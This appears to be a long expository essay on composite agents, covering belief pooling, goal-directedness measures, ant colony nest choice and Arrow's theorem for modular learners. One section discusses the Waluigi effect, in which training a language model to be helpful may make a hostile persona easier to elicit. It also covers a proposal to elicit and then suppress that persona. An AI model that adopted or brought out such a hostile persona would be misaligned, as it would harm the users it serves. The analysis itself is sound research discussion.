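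Under the linear pool, each member's expected utility falls to −0.56. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit some members without harming others. Their proof uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A member's welfare gap equals the entropy of its distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus a measure of how far the pool is from the member's distribution. Unless the members are all identical, a linear pool is more spread out than they are on average, so the weighted average of their welfare gaps is negative and at least one member must lose.

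This result is awkward for the random ballot because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a linear pool is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide. A coalition that uses a random ballot therefore relies on its members to make deals before they vote.

With only two outcomes, even the logarithmic pool cannot benefit one of two members without harming the other. Suppose the robot either sets off or stays, and member i gives setting off a probability of xᵢ. The pool's probability x always lies between x₁ and x₂, and the welfare gap simplifies to

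Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A member gains only if the pool gives the member's favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. If two members give an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, so the first member gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If they give it 0.1 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.5, and both lose. The model can represent a composite that is bad for all its members, like the company with the miserable employees. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues can construct a group of any size in which everyone gains, as long as no member has all the weight.

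It is less clear that cooperation produces the gain. If the charge member were alone and always chose the short round, its expected utility would be −0.11, better than the −0.20 it gets from the pool. It benefits from joining only because, in the model, a lone agent draws its actions at random from its own distribution. An ordinary maximiser would pick its favourite outcome and gain nothing by joining.

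The pool also fails Ngo's requirement of incentive compatibility. The charge member could do better by pretending to be almost certain of the short round, because the pool would then concentrate even more on it. The model has no market, auction or vote to discourage this.

### Splitting the members

A scale-free theory should still work when a composite's members are themselves composites, and part of the model does. If the logarithmic pool of several sub-members equals a member, the sub-members can replace that member and split its weight between them without changing the composite.

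But a member can gain while one of its parts loses. Suppose the charge member is an equal pool of two parts. One gives the short round a probability of 0.08, docking 0.91 and the long round 0.01. The other gives the short round a probability of 0.999. Together they produce the charge member in the table, which gains 0.13 from working with the parcel member. Yet the part that gives docking 0.91 loses 2.19, because the robot now almost always makes the short round. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone benefits, one of the members can be split so that this is no longer true, so whether everyone benefits depends on how finely an observer divides the group.

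They also prove that nearly identical members generally cannot all gain, and that for some groups no choice of weights benefits every member, as when each member is almost certain of a different outcome. But if a composite can be divided in a way that benefits every member, so can all composites close enough to it.

The divisions are far from unique. If a distribution gives every outcome some chance, it can be divided into any number of different members, with any weights. To divide P in two, one can pick almost any distribution as the first member and solve for the second. Being able to divide a distribution mathematically is therefore no evidence that the members exist inside the system.

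### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the Waluigi effect, named after a villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. People have reported that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile responses from it. In the model, a language model is a pool of personas. Luigi is a benevolent persona, and Waluigi is a persona whose log-probabilities are negatively correlated with Luigi's. Lee and colleagues prove theorems and ran no experiments on language models. They use "persona" to name a component of the distribution and don't claim that it can be found in a real network.

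If developers increase Luigi's weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, other personas must offset the increase. Either opposed personas gain weight, or personas that push behaviour in the same direction as Luigi lose some. This follows from the mathematics, but it applies only if training barely changes behaviour, and developers who train a model to be helpful usually want a visible change.

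Lee and colleagues also make the stronger claim that Waluigi's weight must rise if Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no other persona loses weight. But the weights add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose it, Waluigi's weight must fall. The assumptions of this special case contradict each other. Waluigi could still gain weight in other cases, for example if a neutral persona loses weight and both Luigi and Waluigi gain it.

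Their other theorem compares two ways to make harmful outputs less likely. Developers can reinforce Luigi, or bring out Waluigi and then suppress it. For small changes, the greatest possible reduction depends on how well the available personas can be combined to point directly away from the harmful outputs. Bringing out a new persona adds a direction in which developers can push. If the existing directions allow a reduction of 3 units and the new one, at right angles to them, allows 4, together they allow √(3² + 4²) = 5. The second strategy therefore allows a larger reduction whenever Waluigi adds a relevant direction that was missing. The calculation gives both strategies the same budget for suppression but does not count the effort or danger of bringing out a hostile persona, so it is a weak basis for advice to developers.

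### Whether the parts are agents

One critic of hierarchical agency argued that a group of agents is a very poor model of a human mind. This model has been popular with computer scientists since Minsky, but much less so with neuroscientists. The critic expects it to be a poor model of advanced AI systems built around language models too, because their components will have different abilities but won't be much like agents.

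A precise theory of composite agents would be worth pursuing because it could help people specify how an AI system's values should change. For example, a developer can train a model to reduce a mathematical measure of the difference between two distributions, or tell it in words to become less surprised by what it reads. The formula would be more robust, because the verbal instruction relies on the model's own concept of surprise, which may not stay intact under heavy training. This doesn't answer the critic's objection, since a precise theory would be no use if the parts it describes don't exist. But that objection has little force for firms and states, whose parts are people.

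### Whether coalitions are maximisers after all

Other critics accept that the parts are agents but doubt that coalitions differ from maximisers. If two agents combine, they should not settle for an arrangement when another would be better for both. The arrangements that cannot be improved in this way maximise some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, sometimes with a coin toss to break ties. The agents set the weights by bargaining, and the coalition they form is an ordinary maximiser.

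On this account, Alice and Bob's trouble with the cake comes from the particular example. Suppose that a fixed daily budget buys 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob on half of all days, and 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob on the rest. If they split the budget equally every day, each averages 5.5 cakes a day, but if they spend it all on whoever is cheaper to supply that day, each averages 6. A maximiser that weights them equally would choose the second policy, and both should welcome it in advance.

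Ngo accepts the argument for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails when conditions are even slightly less than ideal. Each bargainer has a reason to misstate the cost of their cakes. If Alice learns that her cakes will be the more expensive ones from now on, she has a reason to leave. An ally of Alice might also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert the joint budget to her. Ngo takes such problems as evidence that the theory of maximisers is incomplete, while his critics regard them as practical details.

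How much members' incentives matter depends on the cluster. The members of a delivery robot built by one team cannot lie about their action values or leave. Members that learn to compete for control might misreport, but the second-price auction that Chang and colleagues designed gives them a reason to bid honestly, and at its truthful equilibrium the cluster still acts like a single maximiser.

Another critic suggested that a single agent, not built from parts, could choose to consult others and do what their coalition would want. This agent would still have to work out what the coalition would want, which is the question coalitional agency is supposed to answer.

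## The view that agency lies in the description

One reply to the 2019 post rejected the starting point that someone can, at least in principle, identify the members of a robot, a committee or a coalition. The commenter argued that a physical thing such as a person need not contain an ideal agent or resemble a cluster of them, and that people describe it as an agent because doing so helps them predict it. If so, there is no fact about how many agents a thing contains until somebody says what they are trying to predict.

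### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts two of his strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the intentional stance, the observer predicts its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. The observer should adopt whichever stance gives good predictions for less effort.

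A falling stone fails the test for agency, because Newton's laws give its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, clearly passes. It plays well even when it only reacts to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

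The stance therefore doesn't require the system to have any particular internal structure. It leaves open both Wentworth's conjecture about committees and the broader conjecture in *Agent structure problem* that agent-like behaviour probably comes from agent-like structure.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Without the condition about effort, everything would count as a utility maximiser. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and define a utility function over whole histories:

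u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

Following π always yields 1, the highest possible value. The stone maximises a function that rewards falling in a parabola, and the stamp collector maximises one that rewards accepting the dealer's offers.

This function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what π does in every situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to exclude it. An observer can penalise complicated utility functions, or allow only those whose variables don't include the system's own actions. The commenter on the 2019 post similarly suggested treating models of agents as languages in which some behaviours are simple to describe and others complicated.

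### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's test into a calculation. The observer has two families of explanations for a sequence of actions. A device follows a rule that leads directly from what it has sensed and done to its next action. An agent has a goal and usually takes the action that serves it best. Each family gives the observed actions a probability:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | device d)

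M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | agent with utility function u)

The weights w are the observer's prior probabilities for the explanations, and they add up to 1 within each family. If the observer starts out with no preference between the families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it, while described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of each family's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

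| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the direct route, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it. Neither family fits random movement well, and it is classed as a device only because the device family fits slightly better.

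In another test, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal explained this less well than describing it as a device, with scores of 92.14 and 64.49 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, its score dropped to 30.30.

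A cluster of specialists with a magenta member in charge at first and a green member later would look from outside just like one agent that changes its mind. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so an observer who cares only about prediction has no reason to choose between them.

However, each change of goal adds penalty points to the agent explanation. With four goals, a change around step 100 adds about ln 101 + ln 4, or 6 points. Guessing one of the four possible moves at random adds ln 4, or about 1.4 points, so the new goal has to predict at least five moves to make up for the change. A delivery robot whose members send it back and forth between dock and door at every step would get fewer penalty points if it were described as a device with the rule "if at the dock, leave, and if at the door, go back".

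The verdict also depends on the weights. Suppose the devices include every possible computer program, and the observer gives shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can contain a planner that predicts what a given agent would do. The length of the planner's description then limits how much better the agent explanation can score than the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could also penalise programs that take a long time to run. But if agents' planning isn't penalised too, everything may start to look like an agent, so they would add a heavier penalty for complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, and they subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency".

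### Scoring a cluster

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, they model a system with utility function u as choosing option d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[u | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[u | d′, s]),

where the sum is over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. Of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, this is the most random, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of competence. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

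MEG_u(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where π is the system's real policy, D its decision, S the situation and n the number of options. With several decisions, the observer adds up the bracket over all of them.

One example is a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, since that would be just as unlikely by accident. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

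The measure also works for clusters. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is equally likely to be high or low each morning. If the robot docks, it ends the day with a full battery. If it sets off, it makes a delivery when the battery was high and gets stranded when it was low. When the battery is low, a switch gives control to the charge member, which docks the robot. Otherwise the parcel member sends the robot out. An observer might try three descriptions of the cluster's goal.

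| Goal | Full battery | Delivery | Stranded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge member's | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The parcel member's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Charge plus twice parcels | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 |

The charge member's goal favours docking every morning, but the robot docks on only half of them, so the goal predicts no better than a coin toss. The parcel member's goal predicts every choice on high-battery mornings. On other mornings it predicts nothing, because neither action leads to a delivery. The weighted sum predicts every choice. The robot contains only a switch and two members, and no part of it calculates the sum, but to an observer it behaves like a perfect maximiser of that sum. On the first view, this is how a good cluster should behave.

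But this world is so small that every fixed rule gets a perfect score for some goal. A robot that docked with a high battery and set off with a low one would get the perfect score of 0.69 for a goal that assigns a utility of 2 to getting stranded, 1 to a full battery and 0 to a delivery. A perfect score is informative only if the observer had the goal in mind beforehand, or if the robot faces many more situations than the observer has numbers to adjust.

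MacDermott and colleagues saw the effect of this freedom in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top. They widened the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When they let a neural network search for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those were its goal.

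### Where one system ends

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might even be looking for something yellow. If the maze has only one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves.

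Dennett's followers can accept most of this, since they never claimed that the goal existed independently of the description. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to use a score to predict what the mouse will do in a new maze that contains a lemon. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. They suggest that intervening on a system might distinguish its real goals from others that happen to fit its behaviour.

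Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to train classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode their goals directly, though they grant that the classifiers may have been at fault. The experiment is poor evidence about larger systems, where researchers can examine what a network does at each step as well as its weights.

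Their objection about groups is more directly relevant to clusters. MacDermott's method treats a system as a single agent in a world that doesn't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each choosing its move while watching the other's. Each decision then depends on the other, so an observer can't calculate the probabilities one step at a time. Game theory can solve such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

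This is mainly an obstacle to scoring each mouse separately. The score can be applied to a set of decisions, so an observer can treat both mice's moves as the decisions of one system and ask whether they serve the goal of finding the cheese. If the mice move one after the other, there is no circle, and neither mouse remains as a strategic opponent. Treating the pair as one agent may therefore be simpler than treating it as two.

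In other systems, no part is a complete agent. An agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, and these can come from different places. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma takes the goal from what the patient would have wanted and supplies the rest. In a listed company, the goal of making money for shareholders belongs to a legal entity that cannot think, while the board makes the plans and the employees carry them out.

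A delivery robot could be divided up in the same way. The customer's order contains the goal, a map server has the knowledge, a route planner makes the plan and the wheels move the robot. The planner would work just as well for a different goal. An observer gains nothing by assuming that any one of these parts wants to make deliveries, but can predict the whole arrangement well by assuming that it wants to deliver the parcel. Harsanyi's theorem and Wentworth's committee don't apply here, because both need members with preferences of their own, and the robot's parts have none.

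It can also be unclear where such a system ends. If the robot's owner hires a courier for the last mile, the courier counts as a tool of the delivery system to someone predicting when the parcel will arrive, but as a separate agent to someone predicting a strike.

### Ants choosing a nest

Biologists can test a living group and its members on the same choice. Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* must agree on a new nest when their colony moves. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies a difficult choice between two nest sites, and tested the effect of adding an unattractive decoy site.

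Shops use decoys to make another product look like a better deal. Ants like dark nests and narrow entrances. Suppose one nest is darker and another has a narrower entrance. A third nest with the same narrow entrance but much more light is worse than the second in one respect and better in none. Adding it should not affect the choice between the first two, but it makes the second look more attractive. An ant that changes its mind for this reason violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two original nests depending on the decoy they had experienced, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, had already found the same consistency in colonies.

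This is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which consistent voters form an inconsistent majority. The way a colony decides explains it. Scouts look for sites, and those that find a good one recruit others to it. In ASU News' *Ants compete, recruit to identify best colony*, Pratt describes ants advertising rival sites at the same time, with numbers growing fastest at the better one. Once a site has enough ants, a number biologists call a quorum, the scouts commit to it. They return to the old nest and carry over the queen, the young and the remaining ants.

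Hardly any ant needs to compare the sites. Researchers at the University of Bristol gave colonies a poor nest nearby and a good one further away, and very few ants went back and forth between them. Of the ants that visited the near nest first, 41 per cent later switched to the far one, while only 3 per cent switched in the other direction. If ants kept switching at these rates, about 93 per cent would end up at the good nest. The researchers proposed that each ant has its own threshold for an acceptable nest, staying if a nest meets it and otherwise looking further. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) shows through mathematical models and simulations that such a rule can account for the colony's choice.

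The same division of work protects a colony that has many options. In an experiment with eight sites, half of them good, isolated ants chose a good site half the time, no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two sites, Science News reported, and the colony seldom chose a bad one.

The decoy confuses an isolated ant, which has to do the whole colony's job. In a colony, an ant that assesses the best site may never see the decoy. The experiments therefore compare ants working alone with ants working in a colony, and don't show that a colony corrects the mistakes its members make in their normal role. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (2018), Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik followed this up by testing two rival models of how ants and colonies evaluate their options.

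Not all lone insects are easily swayed. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues (2026) found that bumblebees did not come to prefer flowers that were next to unrewarding ones. However, Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes honeybees and hummingbirds that change their preference between two equally good sources of nectar when a worse one is added.

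Consistency makes it easier to describe the colony as an agent with a stable preference among nests, but it isn't enough by itself, since a stone also falls consistently. Attributing a goal to the colony must also save the observer some work, which it probably does here. "The colony will move to the best nest" is much shorter than an account of hundreds of visits and recruitments, though it is sometimes wrong.

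### When the group does worse

Ant colonies choose better than isolated ants when two nests are almost equally good, but worse when one is clearly better. The likely cause is positive feedback, since ants at a site bring more ants to it. The result comes from Takao Sasaki's doctoral research and is summarised in *Ants are just as clever (and stupid) as people* (2014), a blog post by a collaborator of Pratt's.

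Suppose 55 per cent of the scouts start at one nest and 45 per cent at the other, and that in each round the nests attract ants in proportion to the square of their current numbers. The leading nest's share grows to 60, 69, 83 and then 96 per cent. A single ant is often wrong when the choice is difficult, but a slight tendency among many ants can give the better nest an early lead, which the feedback then enlarges. If the choice is easy, a single ant rarely needs help, while a colony may by chance start with more ants at the worse nest, and the feedback can then lock in the mistake.

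Colonies also differ from isolated ants in how long they take to decide. In *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, isolated ants took longer to move when two nests were similar, although choosing the worse one would have done them less harm. Whole colonies decided faster when the nests were similar.

Other groups and organisms that rely on feedback can be inconsistent. The biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without a brain, changes its preference between foods when the set of options changes. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, including Latty, offered a general explanation in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011). In their model, the chance of choosing the best option depends on the strength of the feedback, and the ideal strength depends on the number of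 options. A group with feedback suited to two options may therefore change its preference when a third is added. They argue that any group that decides by positive feedback will look irrational under some experimental conditions.

Groups that rely on thresholds can do better. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* simulates a group of units that each accept or reject an option. Adding a third, inferior option changed the choices of some units but not the preference of the group. Ant colonies use both thresholds and feedback, so their success with decoys in two sets of experiments doesn't guarantee consistency elsewhere. In *Experience‐dependent flexibility in collective decision‐making by house‐hunting ants* (2011), colonies that already knew the available sites before moving chose more flexibly than fixed preferences would allow. An observer who ignored what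 the ants had learned might mistake this flexibility for inconsistency, as with Wentworth's traveller.

### Groups of language models

Researchers can also run artificial groups repeatedly under controlled conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating several AI systems in a realistic environment and watching how persistently they pursue an outcome when conditions change, without first deciding what any of them wants. They cite Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, who tested how well language models collaborate in invented games. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that the results are useful only if the simulation resembles how people actually use the systems, and that this use may change.

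Separate agents may cooperate because it serves their own goals, so good collaboration doesn't show that a group is best described as one agent. The measure devised by MacDermott and colleagues could address this more directly. An observer would treat the actions of all the models as one set of decisions and score them for a shared outcome, such as how much of a common stock of fish is left after a year, then score each model for the size of its own catch. If the group scored high and the individual models scored low, treating the group as one agent would predict its behaviour better.

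The outcome must not be the text the models write, because that text is their own action. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose choices involve no chance gets a perfect score for its own actions if the observer may pick any utility function. The method also requires the observer to run many different policies in the same environment. The calculation may become intractable in complicated environments, so for now the method suits small simulated worlds best.

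## When separate choosers produce consistent choices

In the 2019 post, loriphos asked which voters can form a coherent cluster and tentatively suggested the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem as a test. The difficulty behind the theorem already appears when three members vote on three options.

Suppose the delivery robot can dock, make a short round or make a long round. The charge member wants to save the battery. The punctuality member prefers a short round because it delivers the urgent parcels on time, but would rather deliver them late on a long round than not at all. The parcel member wants to deliver as many parcels as possible this week, so it prefers a long round now, but would rather dock and make a long round tomorrow than use up the battery on a short one.

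| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Dock | Short round | Long round |
| Punctuality | Short round | Long round | Dock |
| Parcel | Long round | Dock | Short round |

Two members prefer docking to a short round, two prefer a short round to a long one, and two prefer a long round to docking. This is Condorcet's paradox. If every change of plan uses a little power, a series of majority votes can keep the robot cycling through the three plans until its battery is flat.

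Even if the members vote only twice, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the plan. If the members first choose between docking and a short round, docking wins but then loses to a long round. If they start with the two rounds, the robot ends up docking. If they start with docking and a long round, it makes a short round.

Most sets of rankings don't cause this problem. Of the 216 ways in which three members can rank three options without ties, only 12 produce a circle. But a robot that votes at every step will encounter many different sets of rankings, and its designer may want a rule that works for all of them.

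### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any such rule exists. The rule takes each member's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. (unrestricted domain)
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle. (social ordering)
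- If every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group. (weak Pareto)
- How the group ranks A and B depends only on how the members rank A and B. (independence of irrelevant alternatives)
- There is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares. (non-dictatorship)

If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

One standard proof uses the circle above. A set of members is decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever every member of the set does. By the weak Pareto condition, the set of all members is decisive. Suppose we split any decisive set into two parts. Everyone in one part has the charge member's ranking, everyone in the other has the punctuality member's, and everyone outside the set has the parcel member's. Everyone in the decisive set prefers a short round to a long one, so the group does too.

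If the group also prefers docking to a long round, it sides with the charge part against everybody else. If it doesn't, it ranks a long round at least as high as docking. Since it prefers a short round to a long one, it must then prefer a short round to docking, which sides with the punctuality part against everybody else. Either way, one part prevails over all the others, and by independence it would still do so if the members ranked the third option differently. A similar argument shows that this part also decides every other pair of options. So every decisive set of two or more members contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single member, who is a dictator.

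loriphos remarked that the theorem doesn't rule out electorates, because it only shows that no rule works for every set of voters. This is right, but it makes the conditions an odd test for one particular cluster. Independence compares the group's rankings under different sets of members' rankings, so if there is only one set, every rule passes. A designer who knew the three members above could simply declare that the robot prefers docking to a long round and a long round to a short one. This ranking belongs to no member and overrides no unanimous preference. It meets all the conditions, although nothing connects it to what the members want.

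The conditions are a better test of a rule that must handle many sets of rankings. The arbitrator in a cluster of learners needs such a rule, because the members' action values differ from state to state and change as the members learn.

Arrow's demand for a complete ranking is also stronger than necessary to stop the order of votes from deciding the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough for the group's strict preferences to be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), even if its indifference is not. Amartya Sen showed that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other four conditions, but Allan Gibbard found that the only rules satisfying all five give power to a set of oligarchs. The group prefers A to B if all the oligarchs do, but never if any of them strictly prefers B.

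The encyclopedia describes this as an unpromising way to run a society. It may be acceptable for a cluster, because every member can be an oligarch. The cluster is then similar to Wentworth's committee. The main difference is that Gibbard's group treats options as equally good when its oligarchs disagree, while the committee leaves them unranked.

### An arbitrator for learners

In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied Arrow's theorem to clusters of learners. As Simpkins and Isbell restate the result, no arbitrator can satisfy all five of the following conditions if there are three or more actions.

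| Condition | What the arbitrator must do | A rule that becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Handle any members, whatever their action values | Majority voting among members whose rankings fit together |
| Unanimity | Take an action if every member prefers it | Always dock |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Compare two actions using only the members' values for those two | Points for each place in a member's ranking |
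| Scale invariance | Make the same choice if one member's values are all multiplied by 10 | Adding up the values |
| Non-dictatorship | Not let one member always get its way | Always obey the charge member |

Universality must include Arrow's demand that the arbitrator's comparisons never run in a circle. Otherwise, pairwise majority voting would satisfy all five conditions.

Action values, unlike rankings, show how strongly a member prefers one action to another. Arrow deliberately left this information out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Requiring scale invariance has much the same effect. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives an example of what can happen without scale invariance. A bunny has a wolf on its right, with food just beyond. After correcting a small arithmetic error in the example,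 the food member values going right at 0.8 and left at 0.62, and the wolf member values them at −0.4 and 0.95. The totals are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the bunny goes left. If a programmer multiplies the food member's rewards by 10, the totals become 7.6 for right and 7.15 for left, and the bunny walks into the wolf.

Strictly, the impossibility needs a slightly stronger condition than the one in the table. Suppose all the values are positive and the arbitrator multiplies the members' values for each action together. Multiplying one member's values by 10 makes every product ten times larger, so the choice stays the same. The rule also compares two actions without reference to a third, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. But adding a constant to one member's values can change the choice. If docking is worth 1 and 5 to two members and setting off is worth 3 and 2, setting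 off wins by 6 to 5. Adding 1 to both of the first member's values makes docking win by 10 to 8.

Such constants arise easily. If a robot runs indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of 0.1 at every step adds 1 to all of a member's action values without changing its preferences. If an arbitrator ignores both added constants and scaling, all it can use to compare two actions is which one each member prefers, because scaling and adding a constant can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Arrow's theorem then applies. The arbitrator can still multiply the members' values together if the members agree on a zero point, such as the value of doing nothing.

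Points systems satisfy scale invariance but not independence. Suppose the robot can also go to the car wash, and each member gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Two members rank docking first, then a short round, a long round and the car wash. The third ranks a short round first, then docking, a long round and the car wash. Docking gets 8 points and a short round gets 7.

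Suppose the third member falsely puts docking last. Docking drops to 6 points, and the short round wins with 7. No member has changed which of the two it ranks higher, so the result violates independence. Simpkins and Isbell value this condition because it stops a member from changing the cluster's choice by misreporting its preferences. This protection matters little if one team builds all the members, but it matters a good deal if members learn what to report.

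Bhat and colleagues favoured giving up non-dictatorship by adding a module that acts as a "benevolent dictator", an idea Simpkins and Isbell later turned into Arbi-Q. None of these choices is best for every cluster. If the same designer sets all the rewards, it seems sensible to give up scale invariance, because the relative sizes of the rewards are then meaningful. If the members come from different programmers, it may be better to look for restrictions on their preferences.

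### Members whose votes fit together

The economist Duncan Black found the best-known restriction in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as the distance the robot travels in a morning. A member's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. If the number of members is odd and all their preferences are single-peaked on the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle.

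The winner is the median of the members' favourites. Suppose the charge member wants to travel 0 kilometres, the punctuality member 2 and the parcel member 5. Then 2 kilometres beats every alternative, because the charge and punctuality members prefer it to any longer distance, and the punctuality and parcel members prefer it to any shorter one.

Members also gain nothing by exaggerating under this arrangement. If the parcel member reports a preference for 50 kilometres, the median is still 2. The size of its rewards doesn't affect the result either, so the programmers don't need to agree on a scale. But the robot travels 2 kilometres even if the charge member has correctly predicted that the battery will fail after one.

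There are no circles because, among any three options on the line, no member ranks the middle one last. A circle requires some member to do so, since any two majorities share at least one member. Suppose one majority prefers a long round to docking, and another prefers docking to a short round. A member who belongs to both must rank the short round last. In the circle at the start, that was the parcel member. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of three options in a line makes all of these circular rankings single-peaked.

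Sen later found a more general condition, called value restriction. It holds if, for every three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Majority votes then cannot form a circle, again assuming an odd number of members and no ties. This is because the argument from overlapping majorities applies to every neighbouring pair of votes in a circle of three options, so each option must be one member's first choice, another's second and another's last. For example, if every member considers a long round either the best or the worst of the three, voting is consistent even if the preferences are not single-peaked on the line of distances.

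This gives loriphos the simple condition on voters that the post asked for, but the condition is demanding, and three members with different ideal combinations of distance and speed will usually fail it. Suppose their ideals form a triangle on a graph and each member prefers plans closer to its ideal. Any plan that isn't on the line through two members' ideals can be moved straight towards that line, which brings it closer to both ideals. No plan is on all three lines, so there is always some change that two of the three members want.

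Majority voting can also fail when members have narrow interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie. These people will never want less for themselves, so it may be pointless to demand a rule that handles all conceivable preferences. But majority voting still fails for them. Suppose three members of a robot are dividing ten units of battery power, and start with 5, 5 and 0. The first and third members prefer a division of 6, 0 and 4. The second and third then prefer 0, 4 and 6. The first and second then prefer 5, 5 and 0, which is the division they started with. Simple agents that compete for a shared resource are therefore poor candidates for majority rule.

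### Every pattern is possible

If the members' preferences are unrestricted, majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise choices. David McGarvey proved this in 1953 by constructing the voters. To get a majority for docking over a short round, a designer adds two voters. The first ranks docking first, a short round second and the other options after them in some order. The second ranks the other options first, in the reverse order, followed by docking and then a short round.

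Both voters prefer docking to a short round. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes cancel out. The designer can set the group's preference on each pair of options separately by adding two voters for that pair. Three options need at most 6 voters, and ten options, which form 45 pairs, need at most 90. The group's preferences can follow a consistent ranking, run in a circle or contain many circles.

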